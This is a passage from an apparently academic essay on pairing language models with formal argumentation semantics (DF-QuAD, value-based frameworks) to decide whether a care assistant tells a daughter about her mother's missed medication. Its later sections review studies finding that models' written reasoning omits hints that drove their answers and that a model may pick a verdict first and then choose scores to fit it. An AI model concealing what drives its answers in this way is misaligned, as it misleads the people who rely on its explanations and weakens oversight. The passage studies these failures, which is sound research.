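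The label can also be the best one available from a bad list. Other critical questions ask whether a value is legitimate at all, and whether the action would promote or demote some further value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon regard choosing the values as part of formulating the problem, and they note that general-purpose lists often fit particular problems badly. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which much of the research on language models uses, illustrates this. It has ten values, and health is not one of them. Under its definitions, the woman's health could count as security, which includes the safety of the self, or as benevolence, which covers the welfare of people one is close to. The daughter's reassurance could count as benevolence as well. A correct labeller using this list might give two different concerns in the care case the same label. (A value can also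 be absent because no generated argument appeals to it, which is a separate problem.)

Letting the model name values freely causes the opposite problem. In *Growth First, Care Second*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to name in one to four words the value behind each option in 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit advice forums. It produced 2,288 different values. No audience has a ranking of 2,288 values, and when two values are unranked, attacks between the arguments that promote them succeed in both directions, as in the last row of the table. Bench-Capon also points out that an argument under attack can be acceptable to every audience only if there are fewer values than arguments. Otherwise some audience can always rank the attacker's value highest.

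None of the seventeen questions is about the ranking of the values. Even if the labels are accurate, the list is complete and the program is correct, the verdict can still rest on an ordering that nobody involved accepts. A closer reading of the arguments would reveal a wrong label but not this problem, because nothing in the care file establishes whether health outranks autonomy.

### How well models identify values

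Researchers have tested value identification mainly on opinions about public questions, such as whether to ban human cloning. These opinions are closer to the care case than the factual claims used in most experiments on argument graphs, but they do not concern private decisions about a particular person.

*EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses two collections of arguments that people labelled by hand with Schwartz's values. Webis-ArgValues-22 has about 5,000 arguments and Touché23-ValueEval about 9,000. For each of 20 value categories, a system must decide whether the argument appeals to it. On the test portion of the larger collection, GPT-4o was right on 86% of these decisions when it judged all the values at once, but its F1 score was only 0.52. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the values that are present and rarely reports ones that are not. Accuracy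 is much higher than F1 here because most values are irrelevant to most arguments. If an argument appeals to three of the 20 values, a program that always answers "none" is right on 85% of the decisions without finding any of the three.

Asking GPT-4o about one value at a time, with written reasoning, raised F1 to 0.58. Zhu and colleagues' own method reached 0.69. They trained a smaller model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, to label arguments and explain its labels, then ran it five times on each argument. They accepted the values that came up in nearly every run and had GPT-4o judge only the doubtful ones, about three per argument. Newer models may well do better, but even an F1 of 0.69 leaves many disagreements with the human labels.

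They observed that when the prompt defined all the values, GPT models tended to pick those near the beginning or end of the list. If a labelling prompt lists the values in order of importance, with health first and family reassurance last, the values' positions could affect which label T gets.

Chen and colleagues report much better figures for their labels. Two of the researchers reviewed 800 of GPT-4o's labels along with its reasons for them, and both accepted the label in 92% of cases. Their agreement beyond chance was high (Cohen's κ = 0.833, where 1 is perfect). But they saw the model's justification when they judged whether its label was appropriate, and they had not first chosen labels of their own. A careful reviewer could accept either "health" or "family reassurance" as the label for T, and the two labels give opposite verdicts. For a value-based semantics, a more informative measure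 would be how often people working independently choose the same label as the model.

The same researchers did run an independent check on a different step, in which GPT-4o and a clustering program grouped the 2,288 values into four broad categories. Two researchers separately sorted 458 of the values into these categories and agreed on 92.4% of them. The automatic grouping matched theirs on 96.7% of the ones they agreed on. So sorting value words into broad groups seems easy, but deciding which value a particular argument serves is harder.

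### Who should rank the values

For Atkinson and Bench-Capon, whose value ranking applies depends on the purpose of the conversation. In persuasion, the person being persuaded determines the ranking, since people accept an argument only if it succeeds under their own values. In deliberation, where several people have to decide together, no party can impose a ranking, and part of the purpose is to find one that everyone can accept. They add that when earlier cases don't settle a court dispute, judges choose according to the values they want the law to serve. The justification is that the majority of a properly appointed court should reflect its society's prevailing values.

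In the care case, the woman has the strongest claim to set the ranking, because the information is hers and she is competent. The care provider also has a claim, since it is responsible for what the assistant does and could publish a ranking that residents see before they move in or sign up. The daughter's claim looks weaker, though a family that arranges the care together might agree on a ranking at the start. Someone can ask any of these parties for a ranking and hold them to it.

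If the language model supplies the ranking, the formal step contributes much less. When two opposing arguments have different labels, the ranking of those labels determines the verdict. A model that ranks the values after reading the case could choose a ranking that supports the answer it already favours, and the program would then derive that answer. Fixing the ranking in advance at least makes the system treat similar cases alike.

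A fixed ranking of values takes no account of how much of each value is at stake. If health ranks above autonomy, an argument about a skipped vitamin pill defeats an argument about a serious breach of confidence.

### What ranking models show

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between the options in their dilemmas. The researchers calculated how often each of the four broad categories won when it conflicted with another. All three models ranked "Benevolence & Connection" last and favoured "Exploration & Growth", which includes autonomy, over "Security & Stability", which includes the protection of personal well-being. The researchers worry that advice from such models could push many people's decisions in the same direction.

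They also tested whether the order of the options mattered by swapping them, and about 92.5% of the choices stayed the same. They take this as evidence that the models' decisions are robust, which is fair for a study of average preferences. The result is less reassuring for a single decision, because about one choice in thirteen changed for a reason with no moral relevance.

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They wrote 36 scenario templates that set one of Schwartz's values against another, such as an upstream country's power against downstream ecosystems, and turned them into 1,440 questions. GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer expressed a value, and its scores agreed with those of three human annotators about as well as the annotators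 agreed with each other.

All ten models gave benevolence and tradition higher relative priority in concrete conflicts than in an abstract questionnaire, and nine gave conformity lower priority. When prompts demanded an immediate choice and warned that delay would cause systemic failure, security rose in all ten models, while self-direction, Schwartz's nearest equivalent to autonomy, tended to fall. Describing the missed tablets in an urgent tone might therefore be enough to move health above autonomy.

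Assigned roles also had a large effect. The researchers compared a neutral prompt with prompts that gave the model a role for or against a value. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored higher with the supporting role than with the neutral prompt, and lower with the opposing role. They also told two of the models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, to treat one value as their supreme principle. The chosen value ranked first every time, even when it was power, which had ranked ninth for one model and last for the other.

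Without such instructions, GPT-5.2 ranked security first and self-direction fourth, and Qwen3-Max ranked them third and fourth. If health counts as security and autonomy as self-direction, both rankings favour telling the daughter. The preferences Chen and colleagues measured favour not telling her. These categories fit the care case only loosely, and the two studies used different models and measures, so their results may not conflict. But a designer looking up "the model's values" could get opposite rankings depending on which study they used.

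A designer could also take advantage of the models' tendency to follow instructions by putting the woman's own ranking in the prompt. Giving that ranking directly to the program that applies the semantics would be simpler, though, and the program would follow it exactly.

### Systems with some of these parts

Published work covers different parts of a system in which a model labels arguments with values and a value-based semantics evaluates them. Zhu and colleagues mention value-based argument models as one use for value identification, but their experiments cover only the labeling. Chen and colleagues have both labels and verdicts, but the models reach those verdicts by choosing an option directly, with no formal step.

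Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, put the values in the prompt. They tested 12 open models on four collections of moral questions, using prompts that combined a list of values with an ethical theory or suggested a way of reasoning. One of the most effective prompts combined Schwartz's values with care ethics, which emphasizes empathy and duties within relationships. With these prompts, the model both weighs the values and gives the verdict, so nobody can change a ranking and recompute the answer.

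The formal work closest to the care case is *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026). In its example, a household assistant knows that one person has secretly smoked a cigarette and has to decide whether to tell another, perhaps the smoker's partner. People would supply the framework's rules and weights, or the system would infer the weights from context. The researchers suggest that a language model could select the relevant arguments, but they leave this to future work.

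### Weighted reasons instead of a ranking

The starting point is the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, on which an action is permissible if it can be justified by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Individuals can object only on their own behalf, and their objections can't be added together, so two weak ones never amount to a strong one. In DF-QuAD, by contrast, each extra supporter strengthens a claim.

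The framework builds arguments from premises and rules, using a formalism called ASPIC+. Each person has a weight for how strongly a fact bears on each value, and a threshold below which the value gives that person no reason at all. The smoker's weight for privacy is 3, the partner's weight for autonomy is 2, and all the thresholds are 2. The relevant rules are roughly these:

- If the information belongs to a person who is not the one receiving it, that person has a privacy concern.
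- A privacy concern about information that the person considers sensitive is a reason not to disclose it.
- The person's explicit consent cancels that reason.
- The receiver's autonomy is a reason to disclose, because the information helps them make better-informed choices.

The smoker has given no consent, so the rules produce a privacy argument against disclosure, with weight 3, and an argument for disclosure, with weight 2. An attack on an opposing argument fails if the attacking argument has the lower weight, so the privacy argument wins and the assistant does not disclose.

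Varying the smoker's privacy weight, with everything else unchanged, shows how much depends on it.

| Smoker's weight for privacy | Partner's weight for autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | do not disclose |
| 2 | 2 | no verdict, because each argument defeats the other |
| 1 | 2 | disclose, because the privacy reason falls below the threshold |

In the value-based framework, values determine which attacks between existing arguments succeed. Here they also determine which arguments exist. There is also no general ranking of privacy and autonomy, so privacy can take priority in one household but not in another. This is more flexible than a fixed ranking and removes the need for an ordering that nobody endorsed, but someone has to endorse several numbers instead. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect designers to set the weights or infer them from context, since people rarely state them.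 They also acknowledge that participants could manipulate the result by exaggerating their own weights.

The example also shows that a label like "autonomy" omits whose autonomy is at stake, and a value-based framework has no place to record it. The partner's autonomy favours disclosure in the smoking case, while the mother's favours silence in the care case. If a model also labelled the daughter's wish to make informed choices as autonomy, the two arguments would have the same value and neither would be accepted. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues include the person's identity in their arguments along with the value.

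This would change what counts as an argument for telling the daughter. The framework doesn't let one person object solely on the basis of physical harm to another, so the daughter couldn't object just by citing the risk to her mother's health. She could appeal to her own interests, which on Scanlon's account can include concern for other people. The risk to the mother's health would be the mother's own reason, to be weighed against her wish for privacy. A system would need a good justification for weighting the two differently than she does.

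Marcos-Vidal and colleagues point out that restricting the smoking example to two values leaves out health. Their framework can't identify values that its designers didn't list. They recommend treating facts, such as who owns the information or whether its owner has consented, as indisputable, which keeps moral reasoning separate from factual reasoning. If a language model wrongly recorded that the mother's old consent still stood, the consent rule would cancel her privacy argument, however much she valued privacy.

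## What the formal step guarantees and what it assumes

Like the consent rule in the smoking example, DF-QuAD carries a language model's mistakes through to the verdict. Even so, Freedman and colleagues describe their system's outputs as "provably contested", and part of the appeal of a formal step is that people can prove things about it. A guarantee of this kind could mean any of these:

- The calculation is correct and repeatable, so the same graph always gives the same result.
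- The verdict depends on the graph in known ways. For example, strengthening an argument for telling the daughter never lowers the final strength of "the assistant should tell the daughter".
- The verdict is right, meaning that the assistant really should do what the system concludes.

Researchers have proved results about the calculation and how the verdict depends on the graph. But nobody has proved that the verdicts are right, and a proof about the formula alone could not show that.

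### What the proofs cover

DF-QuAD is deterministic, so the same graph always gives the same result. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, studied a family of semantics that includes DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. He proved that in a graph without cycles, every argument has exactly one final strength, and that a program can compute all the strengths in a single pass from the leaves, in time proportional to the size of the graph.

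Graphs with loops are harder to evaluate, because the program has to recalculate the strengths repeatedly and they may never settle. Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018), in *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, showed that no semantics that adds up strengths in this way settles on every graph. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, studied DF-QuAD with every base score at 0.5. They sketched a proof that a set of final strengths always exists, but only conjectured that it is unique. If two arguments with base scores of 0.5 attack each other and nothing else affects them, both end with a strength of 1/3.

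Potyka also found that rules with stronger guarantees that strengths will settle are less able to move an argument away from its base score. One cautious version of DF-QuAD divides every change by a constant. With a constant of 5, the strengths settle on any graph, loops included, in which no argument has more than four attackers and supporters in total. In the care case, the objection "two missed doses of this drug carry little risk", scored 0.5, then lowers the health argument from 0.8 to 0.72, where ordinary DF-QuAD lowers it to 0.4. The health argument is still stronger than the request for confidence, at 0.7, so the assistant tells the daughter, which it would not do under ordinary DF-QuAD.

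On trees, several properties of DF-QuAD let a person predict how a change will affect the result. The table applies them to the graph with the health risk at 0.8, the request at 0.7 and a neutral root.

| Property | Effect in the care case |
|---|---|
| The same graph always gives the same result | The root is 0.55 on every run |
| An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score | The request stays at 0.7 |
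| Only arguments with a path to a given argument affect it | An objection to the health argument leaves the request at 0.7 |
| Raising a pro argument's score never lowers the root | Raising the health risk to 0.9 moves the root to 0.6 |
| Attack and support have mirror-image effects | Swapping the two links moves the root to 0.45 |

Freedman and colleagues proved the fourth property and a similar one for adding arguments, because people who dispute a decision need to know which way a change will push it. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) extends such results to weights on the links.

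"Never" in the fourth row still allows an argument's strength to stay the same. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) reports that DF-QuAD satisfies monotonicity but not strict monotonicity. Roughly, this means that a stronger set of attackers cannot raise an argument's strength but may fail to lower it. Quadratic energy satisfies the strict version. The difference matters when a model is overconfident. Suppose it scores the health risk at 1. The combined support is then 1 whatever else is on that side, and the root stays above 0.5 unless an attacker also reaches 1. Even if the woman had five reasons for secrecy, each scored 0.9, the DF-QuAD result would still be that the assistant should tell her daughter. Under quadratic energy, the root would end at about 0.04.

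None of these properties concerns whether the arguments are true, and the last row of the table leads to a short proof that they don't guarantee a right verdict. Suppose a model swaps the links by mistake, so that the health risk attacks telling the daughter and the request for confidence supports it. DF-QuAD still has all its properties on this graph, and it correctly calculates a root of 0.45, which gives the verdict not to tell her. The original graph gave the opposite verdict. At most one of the two can be right, so the properties aren't enough to make a verdict right. The same reasoning applies to any semantics that treats attack and support symmetrically.

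### Could the model do the calculation itself?

A guarantee of correct calculation matters more if language models make mistakes when they apply a semantics themselves. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*. They generated random graphs of 6 to 25 arguments in which attack was the only relation, gave models the complete list of attacks, and explained the steps for finding the grounded extension. On 2,000 test graphs, GPT-4o found exactly the right set 54% of the time and GPT-3.5 15% of the time.

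Some of the errors would be serious in the care case. Models cited attacks that were not in the graph, misread labels they had assigned earlier, or stopped too soon. In the example where the written agreement (P) attacks the request (R), which attacks the health argument (H), a model that stopped after accepting P would never evaluate H, so the assistant would have no verdict to give the daughter.

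Li and colleagues sharply raised the accuracy of two small models, to 95% and 97%, by training them on 60,000 examples with worked solutions. On graphs of 26 to 35 arguments, larger than any in the training set, the models averaged 80% and 85%. Models released since then would probably do better without special training, but an ordinary program gets every one of these graphs right with very little computation, so there is little reason to accept even a 3% error rate from a model.

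Li and colleagues gave their models the graph, but in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* the models had only the text of a debate and were not told which argument attacked or supported which. The texts were the play *Twelve Angry Men*, whose three acts contained 39, 33 and 11 arguments, and 19 debates from the website DebatePedia, with about 13 arguments each. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B ranked the arguments by strength. The researchers compared these rankings with the ones that QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, produced from the graphs with every base score set to 0.5.

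They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. With a plain prompt, the average was 0.11 on both collections. The best prompt, which included three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, raised it to 0.46 on DebatePedia and 0.35 on *Twelve Angry Men*. The models did best on the play's shortest act. When they shuffled the arguments without changing the links, Llama 3's correlation under that prompt fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. This suggests the model relied partly on the order of the conversation. DeepSeek R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, did no better than the best of the other four on the play and worse than all of them on DebatePedia.

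These figures combine several possible failures. A model could misidentify the links, or identify them correctly and then weigh them differently from QuAD. When the researchers asked the models to list the links, their F1 score with the best ranking prompt was 0.71 on DebatePedia and 0.56 on the play, so many links were wrong or missing before any weighing. Every argument also started at 0.5, so QuAD did not account for how good an argument was in itself. The researchers prompted the models to consider logical strength, so a model that ranked a weak but unchallenged argument low could be judging sensibly and still disagree with QuAD.

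A 2026 experiment by Han and colleagues is more relevant to ArgLLM designers. It replaced the formula with a language model that read the whole scored graph. This model predicted the debate's outcome correctly in 75.07% of 2,186 cases, compared with 78.41% for DF-QuAD and 73.92% for a model that saw only the texts of the arguments. The experiment did not check how often the first model's answers matched the formula's, so it is unclear whether that model was applying the formula imperfectly. There is also a recorded answer to who won each debate, but not to whether to tell the daughter.

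There are good reasons to leave the calculation to a program, but they don't imply that its verdict deserves more confidence than its inputs.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can put the problem like this:

1. The verdict is a function of the graph alone.
2. A language model wrote the whole graph, and nobody has checked it.
3. So the verdict is no better founded than the model's output.

The first premise needs a small correction, because the verdict also depends on the semantics and the threshold, which a designer chooses. As the comparison with quadratic energy showed, two reasonable formulas can give opposite verdicts on the same scores. Under QuAD, an argument with very strong attackers and no supporters can have a strength of 0, and adding one very weak supporter can raise it sharply. DF-QuAD, which Rago and colleagues introduced, removes such jumps, but they thought that either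 rule might be better depending on the application. The correction doesn't help the defender much, though, because a designer's choice of formula contains no information about this woman or her tablets.

When a language model writes the final answer, as in the pipeline by Castagna and colleagues, the premise does not hold at all and the formal step guarantees even less.

The second premise accurately describes the basic ArgLLM, but not the original uses of the formula. In an example from Rago and colleagues, a design team chooses between controlling a room's ventilation through a central building management system and letting the occupants control it. One argument for central control is that elderly occupants need simpler settings. Three arguments attack that one, including that the building is aimed at young professionals. If every option and argument starts at 0.5, the argument about elderly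 occupants falls to about 0.06. Central control still ends at 0.77, mostly because it saves energy, against 0.5 for occupant control. People who know the building can supply such arguments and notice when one is false. The arithmetic is the same when a language model writes the graph, but the process no longer includes that check unless someone adds it.

The sceptic's conclusion that the verdict is no better than the model's output is ambiguous. If "the model's output" means the arguments, links and scores, the sceptic is right. A fixed formula cannot add facts about the woman that its inputs lack, and if the scores are worthless, so is the result. But "the model's output" could also mean the answer the model would give if asked directly whether to tell the daughter, and the argument doesn't show that the verdict is no better than that answer. A person may estimate a room's area better by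 guessing its length and width and multiplying them on a calculator than by guessing the area directly, even though the estimate is only as good as the two guesses. Similarly, a model may judge separate considerations better than the whole question. Whether it does needs testing, and for ethical decisions the test needs some agreed standard for the final answer.

### When the verdict is only the larger of two scores

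The sceptic's case is strongest for the smallest graph. Suppose the root has a neutral base score of 0.5, one supporter with strength s and one attacker with strength a. If a ≥ s, DF-QuAD gives

σ(root) = 0.5 − 0.5 · (a − s) = 0.5 + 0.5 · (s − a)

If s > a, it gives

σ(root) = 0.5 + (1 − 0.5) · (s − a) = 0.5 + 0.5 · (s − a)

The same formula covers both cases. Rago, Čyras and Toni proved the general version, which replaces s with the combined strength of all supporters and a with the combined strength of all attackers.

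The root's strength is above 0.5 exactly when s is greater than a. So in a depth-1 ArgLLM with a neutral root, the assistant tells the daughter the secret if the model's score for the health risk is higher than its score for the request, and otherwise keeps it. Quadratic energy also moves the root towards the stronger side, so the choice of semantics doesn't affect the decision in this case, and a program that only compared the two scores would reach the same one.

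The model also scored each argument without seeing the other. An ArgLLM of this size asks a model to rate two considerations out of 100 and follows the higher rating, a procedure few people would call formal reasoning. It also displays the arguments and rescales the difference between the ratings.

If the model also estimates the root's base score, that is a third number from the same source. This score is the model's initial opinion, and it sets how much better one side's argument has to be than the other's. With a base score of 0.7, the attacker has to lead by about 0.29 before the verdict changes to "do not tell". With a base score of 0.4, the supporter has to lead by more than about 0.17 for the verdict to be "tell".

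### Depth, breadth and outside input

At depth 2, the root still compares two strengths, but an argument's strength can now differ from the score the model gave it. If an objection with score o attacks the health argument and nothing supports the argument, its strength becomes s · (1 − o). With s = 0.8 and a = 0.7, the assistant tells the daughter only if o is below 0.125. The verdict now depends on three separate judgments that the model may never have considered together, so it could well differ from the model's direct answer. But all three judgments still come from one model. If that model tends to exaggerate medical risks, it may both overrate the health argument and underrate the objection.

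With more arguments on each side, the neutral root's score depends on each side's combined strength, so the number of arguments matters. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* uses graphs of this shape, with a single layer and any number of attackers and supporters. The formula assumes that each argument is a separate reason. Suppose the health risk scores 0.6 and the request 0.7, which puts the root at 0.45. If the model then rewords the health argument and scores it 0.6 again, the combined support is 0.84 and the root rises to 0.57, so the assistant would tell the daughter only because the model repeated an argument. A basic ArgLLM avoids this at depth 1 by allowing one argument per side, but this leaves out any other good reasons on that side.

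Information from outside the model changes the argument more than extra size does. Suppose a pharmacist who knows the drug replaces the model's 0.8 for the health risk with 0.3. The root falls to 0.3, and the assistant keeps the secret. The decision still depends on the model's unchecked 0.7 for the request, but much less than before, because that score could be too high by almost 0.4 without changing the verdict.

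Existing systems take in outside material at several points. In Dejl and colleagues' app, a user can add arguments and have the system build the graph from a document. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026), the paper behind ArgEval, keeps DF-QuAD and trees of depth 1 or 2 but puts a decision option at the root and builds its graphs from policy documents. A model may still misread a policy, but the people who wrote it can be asked what it means. *Neurosymbolic Learning* trains the scoring model itself, using the formula's result as part of the training signal. For factual claims, training on known answers can improve the scores. For decisions like the care case, the training would need verdicts that some group of people had agreed on, and the scores would then reflect that group's views.

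### What can be said for the formal step

The best reply to the sceptic is that a graph makes mistakes easier to find and correct. If a chatbot says "tell the daughter", a false belief about the drug may have influenced the answer without appearing in it. In a graph, the claim "two missed doses of this drug carry little risk" appears with its score, and a pharmacist can check it quickly. An argument affects only those it has a path to, so correcting this one changes only the health argument and the root. The reviewer can also calculate how much the correction matters, as with the cutoff of 0.125.

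Rago and colleagues used their formula in a similar way. When its ranking of the options conflicted with a user's intuition because the graph was incomplete, their method recommended changes to the graph. It seems right for a care provider, too, to treat a surprising result as a reason to look for missing information.

The reply depends on someone reviewing the arguments before the assistant acts. It also works better for sentences than for scores, because a pharmacist can say whether the sentence about missed doses is true, but it is less clear what would show that the request for confidentiality deserves 0.7 rather than 0.6. A reviewer who reads only the graph will miss any consideration the model left out.

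The provider can publish DF-QuAD and its threshold before any dispute arises, so that residents and families can object to how the formula weighs arguments or ask for a higher threshold for disclosing. A daughter who complains loudly cannot change the formula. By contrast, a language model acting as judge weighs each case afresh, so there is no settled rule to object to. However, the formula guarantees equal treatment only for identical graphs, not for similar residents. If the model scores one woman's request at 0.7 and another's at 0.85 because the second was worded more firmly, the public rule can produce different verdicts.

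Defenders can also point out that every formal guarantee is conditional. For example, a proof that the software at a railway crossing never raises the barrier while a train is approaching assumes that the sensors detect trains. The proof is still useful because it limits the remaining risk to the sensors and hardware, which engineers can test separately. Similarly, a proof about DF-QuAD rules out one source of error and leaves the arguments, links and scores to be checked.

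This is a good defence of the formal step as a component, but the comparison has a limit. Testing the assumption about the sensors is much easier than establishing the claim about the crossing without a proof. For the care case, the corresponding guarantee would be that the verdict is right if the graph contains every important consideration, the links and scores are right, and DF-QuAD weighs them properly. Those conditions contain most of the ethical question. Someone who could confirm that health deserves 0.8 and confidentiality 0.7, on a scale where the higher number should win, would already know what the assistant should do. The conditional guarantee is more useful for the factual parts of the graph, such as the risk of a missed dose or whether a written agreement exists, because people can check these without first settling the decision.

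### Trust in the notation

The formal presentation could also make people trust the inputs more than they should. Dejl and colleagues' app labels the base scores as "confidence" and the root's final strength as its final confidence, so a care worker could easily read a final strength of 0.55 as a 55% chance that telling the daughter is right. The number means only that the model scored one argument 0.1 higher than another. A manager who hears that the system has "formal guarantees" could likewise trust it too much without learning that what has been proved is that the formula is monotonic.

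The experiments on these systems mostly do not measure whether people trust the explanations the right amount. Freedman and colleagues, for example, measured accuracy and left human evaluations for future work. Li and colleagues asked ten non-experts which of four models' explanations of graph calculations were most understandable or helpful, using 50 questions, and the results favoured training on human feedback. But a person can find an explanation clear and still trust it too much or too little.

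A direct test would give one group of care staff a mistaken verdict as a short written recommendation, give another group the same verdict as a scored graph, and count how many people in each group noticed the mistake. The result is hard to predict because the graph shows the false premise as a separate sentence, which should make the mistake easier to notice, but its two-decimal scores might discourage people from questioning the premise. The test should include different kinds of mistakes, because staff may spot a false statement about a drug and still accept a badly chosen score.

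## Whether the explanation is faithful, and to what

Even a care worker who spots every false statement in a graph may not know why the system decided as it did. Suppose the assistant tells the daughter and explains that going without the tablets put her mother's health at risk. The explanation is plausible if the family finds it convincing, true if going without the tablets really was dangerous, and faithful if the system reached its verdict because of that danger. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects a model's internal reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers should keep faithfulness separate from plausibility, as Patil (2025) notes in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*.

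An explanation can be faithful, true or convincing without being the other two. If a model invents the woman's written agreement and the formula counts it, a graph that shows the agreement is faithful to the calculation but false. If the danger is real but the model was responding to the daughter's insistent tone, an explanation that cites the danger is true and probably convincing, but unfaithful.

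### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether this text reveals what drives the answer. They gave two early chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, multiple-choice questions, and reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the models often picked the option that the pattern favoured but never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed justifications for that answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

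Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They planted hints in exam questions and examined the cases where a hint had influenced the answer. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length is a poor sign of faithfulness.

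Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with openly available weights, using 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, and the highest rate was for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025. So some newer models are much better at this. But in a keyword count, acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5% of cases in the models' preliminary "thinking" text and only about 28.6% in the answers themselves, which are what most users read. The measurements are also rough, since three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

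Unlike exam questions, ethical decisions often have no right answer, but the hints have everyday equivalents in the care case. For example, the daughter might write that she is sure the assistant will let her know if anything is wrong. In Young's study, models acknowledged hints that play on their tendency to agree with the user only 53.9% of the time. They seem unlikely to report such an influence more reliably when there is no answer key.

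### Faithful by construction

Argument graphs are supposed to solve this problem. Freedman and colleagues compare a QBAF to a decision tree, a program that reaches a conclusion by asking a series of questions (is the blood pressure above 160? has the patient missed more than one dose?). The rules a decision tree applies are also the explanation of its output, so the explanation can't misdescribe the calculation. Similarly, the program that evaluates a QBAF computes the verdict from the same arguments, links and scores it displays. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* calls such explanations "faithful by construction" and states that ArgLLMs provide faithful explanations but language models on their own do not.

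The claim is correct about the formal step. The verdict depends only on the graph, because the formula has no other inputs. A reader can also find out exactly how much each link in the graph mattered by deleting it and recomputing the root, as *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does. In the depth-2 graph for telling the daughter, for example, the health risk starts at 0.8, an objection to it at 0.5 and the request for confidence at 0.7. With a neutral starting value, the root ends at 0.35.

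| Link deleted | Root without it | Contribution of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Health argument to the root | 0.15 | +0.20 |
| Request to the root | 0.70 | −0.35 |
| Objection to the health argument | 0.55 | −0.20 |

The request contributed most to the decision to keep the secret. A chain of thought doesn't allow a comparable attribution, because deleting a sentence and rerunning the model produces a new text that may differ for unrelated reasons. Jin and colleagues specify that their attributions hold "within" the explicit decision mechanism, and they leave the question of whether the attributions help people to future work.

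The comparison with decision trees is weaker in two respects. First, a decision tree is a policy that applies the same questions to every patient, so someone who has read it knows how it will treat the next one. An ArgLLM's formula is fixed, but the model writes a new graph for each case, so a reader can't infer the score for the next resident's health risk from the 0.8 given to this woman's. Second, a tree's inputs are usually measurements that exist whether or not anyone builds a tree, whereas an ArgLLM's inputs are judgments that a model makes after it has been told what the decision is about.

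The formula also uses less of the graph than a reader does, since its inputs are the links and the numbers but not the sentences. If someone replaced "two days without the tablets puts her health at risk" with "her daughter lives ten minutes away" and left the score at 0.8, the verdict would be the same. The sentence explains the verdict only if it is the reason for the score, and the program can't guarantee that, because a language model produced the score.

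Lyu and colleagues, whose work Young describes, avoid this gap by having a model translate a question into program code and then running the code, so a person reads the same text that the computer executes. Young points out that the approach doesn't extend to open-ended questions that can't be translated into code. ArgLLMs can handle such questions because they leave the arguments in ordinary language and formalise only the links and scores. The formal step therefore doesn't process the wording of the arguments, which is the part of the graph that people find most informative.

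### A verdict chosen before the arguments

The graph does not explain why the model wrote these arguments and gave them these scores. The worry is that the model settles on an answer first and then chooses scores to fit. Suppose it is inclined to tell the daughter. It writes a strong argument about her mother's health and scores it 0.85, writes a weak version of the argument about the request for confidence and scores it 0.4, and DF-QuAD returns 0.725. The graph faithfully describes this calculation, but the calculation made no difference to the outcome.

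The formula allows a model to choose scores that produce a predetermined result. With a neutral root and one argument on each side, the root ends at any target strength t when the supporting score minus the attacking score equals 2t − 1. For a target of 0.6, the model can use any pair of scores in which the supporting score is 0.2 higher.

An ArgLLM scores each argument in a separate request, so the model has no memory of an earlier decision. But the request for every argument next to the root includes the claim being decided, so a model with a settled leaning towards disclosure would still bring that leaning to each of these requests, without having to plan anything. There is some evidence that models settle on answers early. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes an experiment called "Reasoning Theater", in which researchers examined models' internal activity and found that the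 models kept producing reasoning after they had locked in an answer.

Asking the model why it chose 0.85 wouldn't settle the matter, because its reply would also need checking. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates its explanations by the same process as its answers, without access to information about that process.

Even if the model decides first and finds its arguments afterwards, as people often do, the arguments can still be good. If the health argument is true and outweighs the request, it justifies the disclosure to the family, however the model arrived at it. Someone who wants to know only whether this decision was defensible can therefore examine the arguments and ignore how the model reached its decision. But if the model decided first, the graph is no evidence for the verdict beyond what the arguments themselves show, and the scores deserve no weight.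 The actual cause of the decision also matters to anyone who has to predict the system's behaviour. If it was the daughter's tone, the provider should expect disclosures whenever a relative is insistent, and could not learn this from the graph.

### Testing for it

Several tests could distinguish scores that depend on the arguments from scores that depend on a prior answer.

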